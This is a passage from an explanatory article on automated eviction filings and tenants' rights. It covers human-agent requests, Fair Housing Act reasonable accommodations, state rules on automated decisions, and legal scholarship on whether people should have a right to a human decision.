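
### An agent who can't stop the filing

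Suppose a tenant asks to speak to a human agent at 4 pm on a Friday. The landlord complies with the Act if it offers her a call at 3 pm on Monday. Its software could still file for eviction that morning, before the call, because her request doesn't pause anything.

The call may not help even if it comes in time, because the Act doesn't require the agent to have any authority over the account. It defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the company. An agent in an outsourced call centre might see only the balance and be unable to correct it or delay the filing. The agent who reportedly heard about Mack's surgery may have been in the same position.

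Giving every agent the power to cancel an eviction would create other problems, including the favouritism that automation is supposed to prevent. Agents would need only the power to place a short hold and pass the case to a named manager, much as a bank employee can freeze a card without deciding whether the customer is liable for a payment. The landlord would risk a few days' delay, and the tenant would still have her home when the manager decided.

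### Disability and uniform rules

The managers in Charleston treated all tenants who were behind on rent alike to avoid appearing to discriminate, but applying the same rule to everyone discriminates against some tenants with disabilities. The federal Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations, which are changes to their rules or practices that a disabled person may need to have an equal opportunity to use and enjoy a home.

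A tenant whose disability payment arrives on the 5th might ask to pay rent on the 6th. A tenant with a memory impairment might ask for a phone call as well as an email. Whether a change is reasonable depends on the person's disability, how the change would help and what it would cost the landlord. The Fair Housing Act doesn't require a human to make this assessment, but software that has only a balance and a due date lacks the information to make it.

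A short illness may not count as a disability, so the tenant just out of hospital might have no claim. The change a tenant asks for must also be connected to the disability, and courts have disagreed about how far the duty covers financial difficulties. In *Salute v. Stratford Greens* (1998), an appeals court held that a landlord did not have to accept housing vouchers as an accommodation, because the tenants' difficulty was their poverty, not their disabilities. In *Giebeler v. M&B Associates* (2003), another court ruled for a man with AIDS who could no longer work and wanted his mother to rent an apartment for him. Neither case was about an eviction for late rent, and in both the landlord would have received its full rent.

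Tenants generally have to ask for an accommodation, but they don't have to use legal terms. A tenant who tells an AI assistant that their disability payment comes on the 5th could be making a request. If the assistant replies only that rent is due on the 1st, the landlord may have refused an accommodation without any employee knowing that the tenant asked. The assistant should therefore refer such messages to staff.

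Tenants can enforce the Fair Housing Act themselves, unlike California's Act. They can complain to the federal housing department within a year or sue within two. The duty covers most rented homes, including those of many landlords with far less than $500 million in revenue. Exceptions include some small buildings where the owner also lives.

### State rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has written rules that come closer to a right to a human decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about housing, lending, jobs and some other matters. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. Under one exception, a business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so a person may become involved only after the software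 has decided.

The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This is stricter than California's definition of a customer service agent. It also goes beyond the meaningful-involvement rule for American debt-collection lawyers, which doesn't specify what they must review. But the rules refer to providing or denying housing, which clearly includes refusing to rent, while a tenant would have to argue that an eviction filing also denies housing.

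Minnesota's privacy law lets someone who loses out because of certain automated profiling question the result, learn the reason and see the data behind it. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reassessed. This would help a tenant whose score fell because a payment went to the wrong account, though it would do less for one whose data was accurate but left out an illness. The law covers only organisations that handle large amounts of personal data, so it doesn't apply to many landlords.

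Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. The original version let people appeal adverse decisions in areas including housing and lending, with human review where technically feasible. Industry objected to the burden, and legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect.

### Whether people should have a general right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good general case for such a right. He writes mainly about decisions by the state and examines four possible justifications for the right. One is accuracy, but machines sometimes make fewer mistakes than the officials they replace. Another is that people want to take part in decisions about them and hear the reasons, but human officials often decide without a hearing or a proper explanation.

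A third possible reason for a right to a human decision is that the state should treat people as individuals and reason about their cases. Huq replies that human decision-makers also generalise, as the Dutch student grants officials did. The last possible reason is that a machine's decision in one person's case can harm other people. Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision either, because human decisions can also harm others.

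Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could go to court if a tool was badly designed, inaccurate or discriminatory. This right would have suited Wells Fargo's borrowers, because a court could have examined the faulty formula. Green's research on human oversight also supports Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban draw on the American tradition of due process to argue that people need a way to challenge decisions about themselves, even if the software making them is good on average. A right to contest would still let a landlord's software make the first decision in routine cases, provided that a tenant could present her evidence before she lost anything important.

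In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. Unlike software, a judge who orders an eviction could one day face one. Their argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than software. It is harder to apply to a landlord's decision to file than to a court's judgment, because nobody expects a landlord to be impartial.

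Calibrated error estimates also don't show which decisions are wrong, which matters in cases of hardship. Suppose software estimates that 2 per cent of a batch of 1,000 eviction filings are wrong, and 20 of them are. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, but the landlord can identify the 20 tenants only with information the software didn't have.

Huq could answer that software can ask tenants about illness and use their replies. That would help with circumstances the designers had thought of. In other circumstances, the software would need either a rule that nobody has written yet or a person to send the case to.
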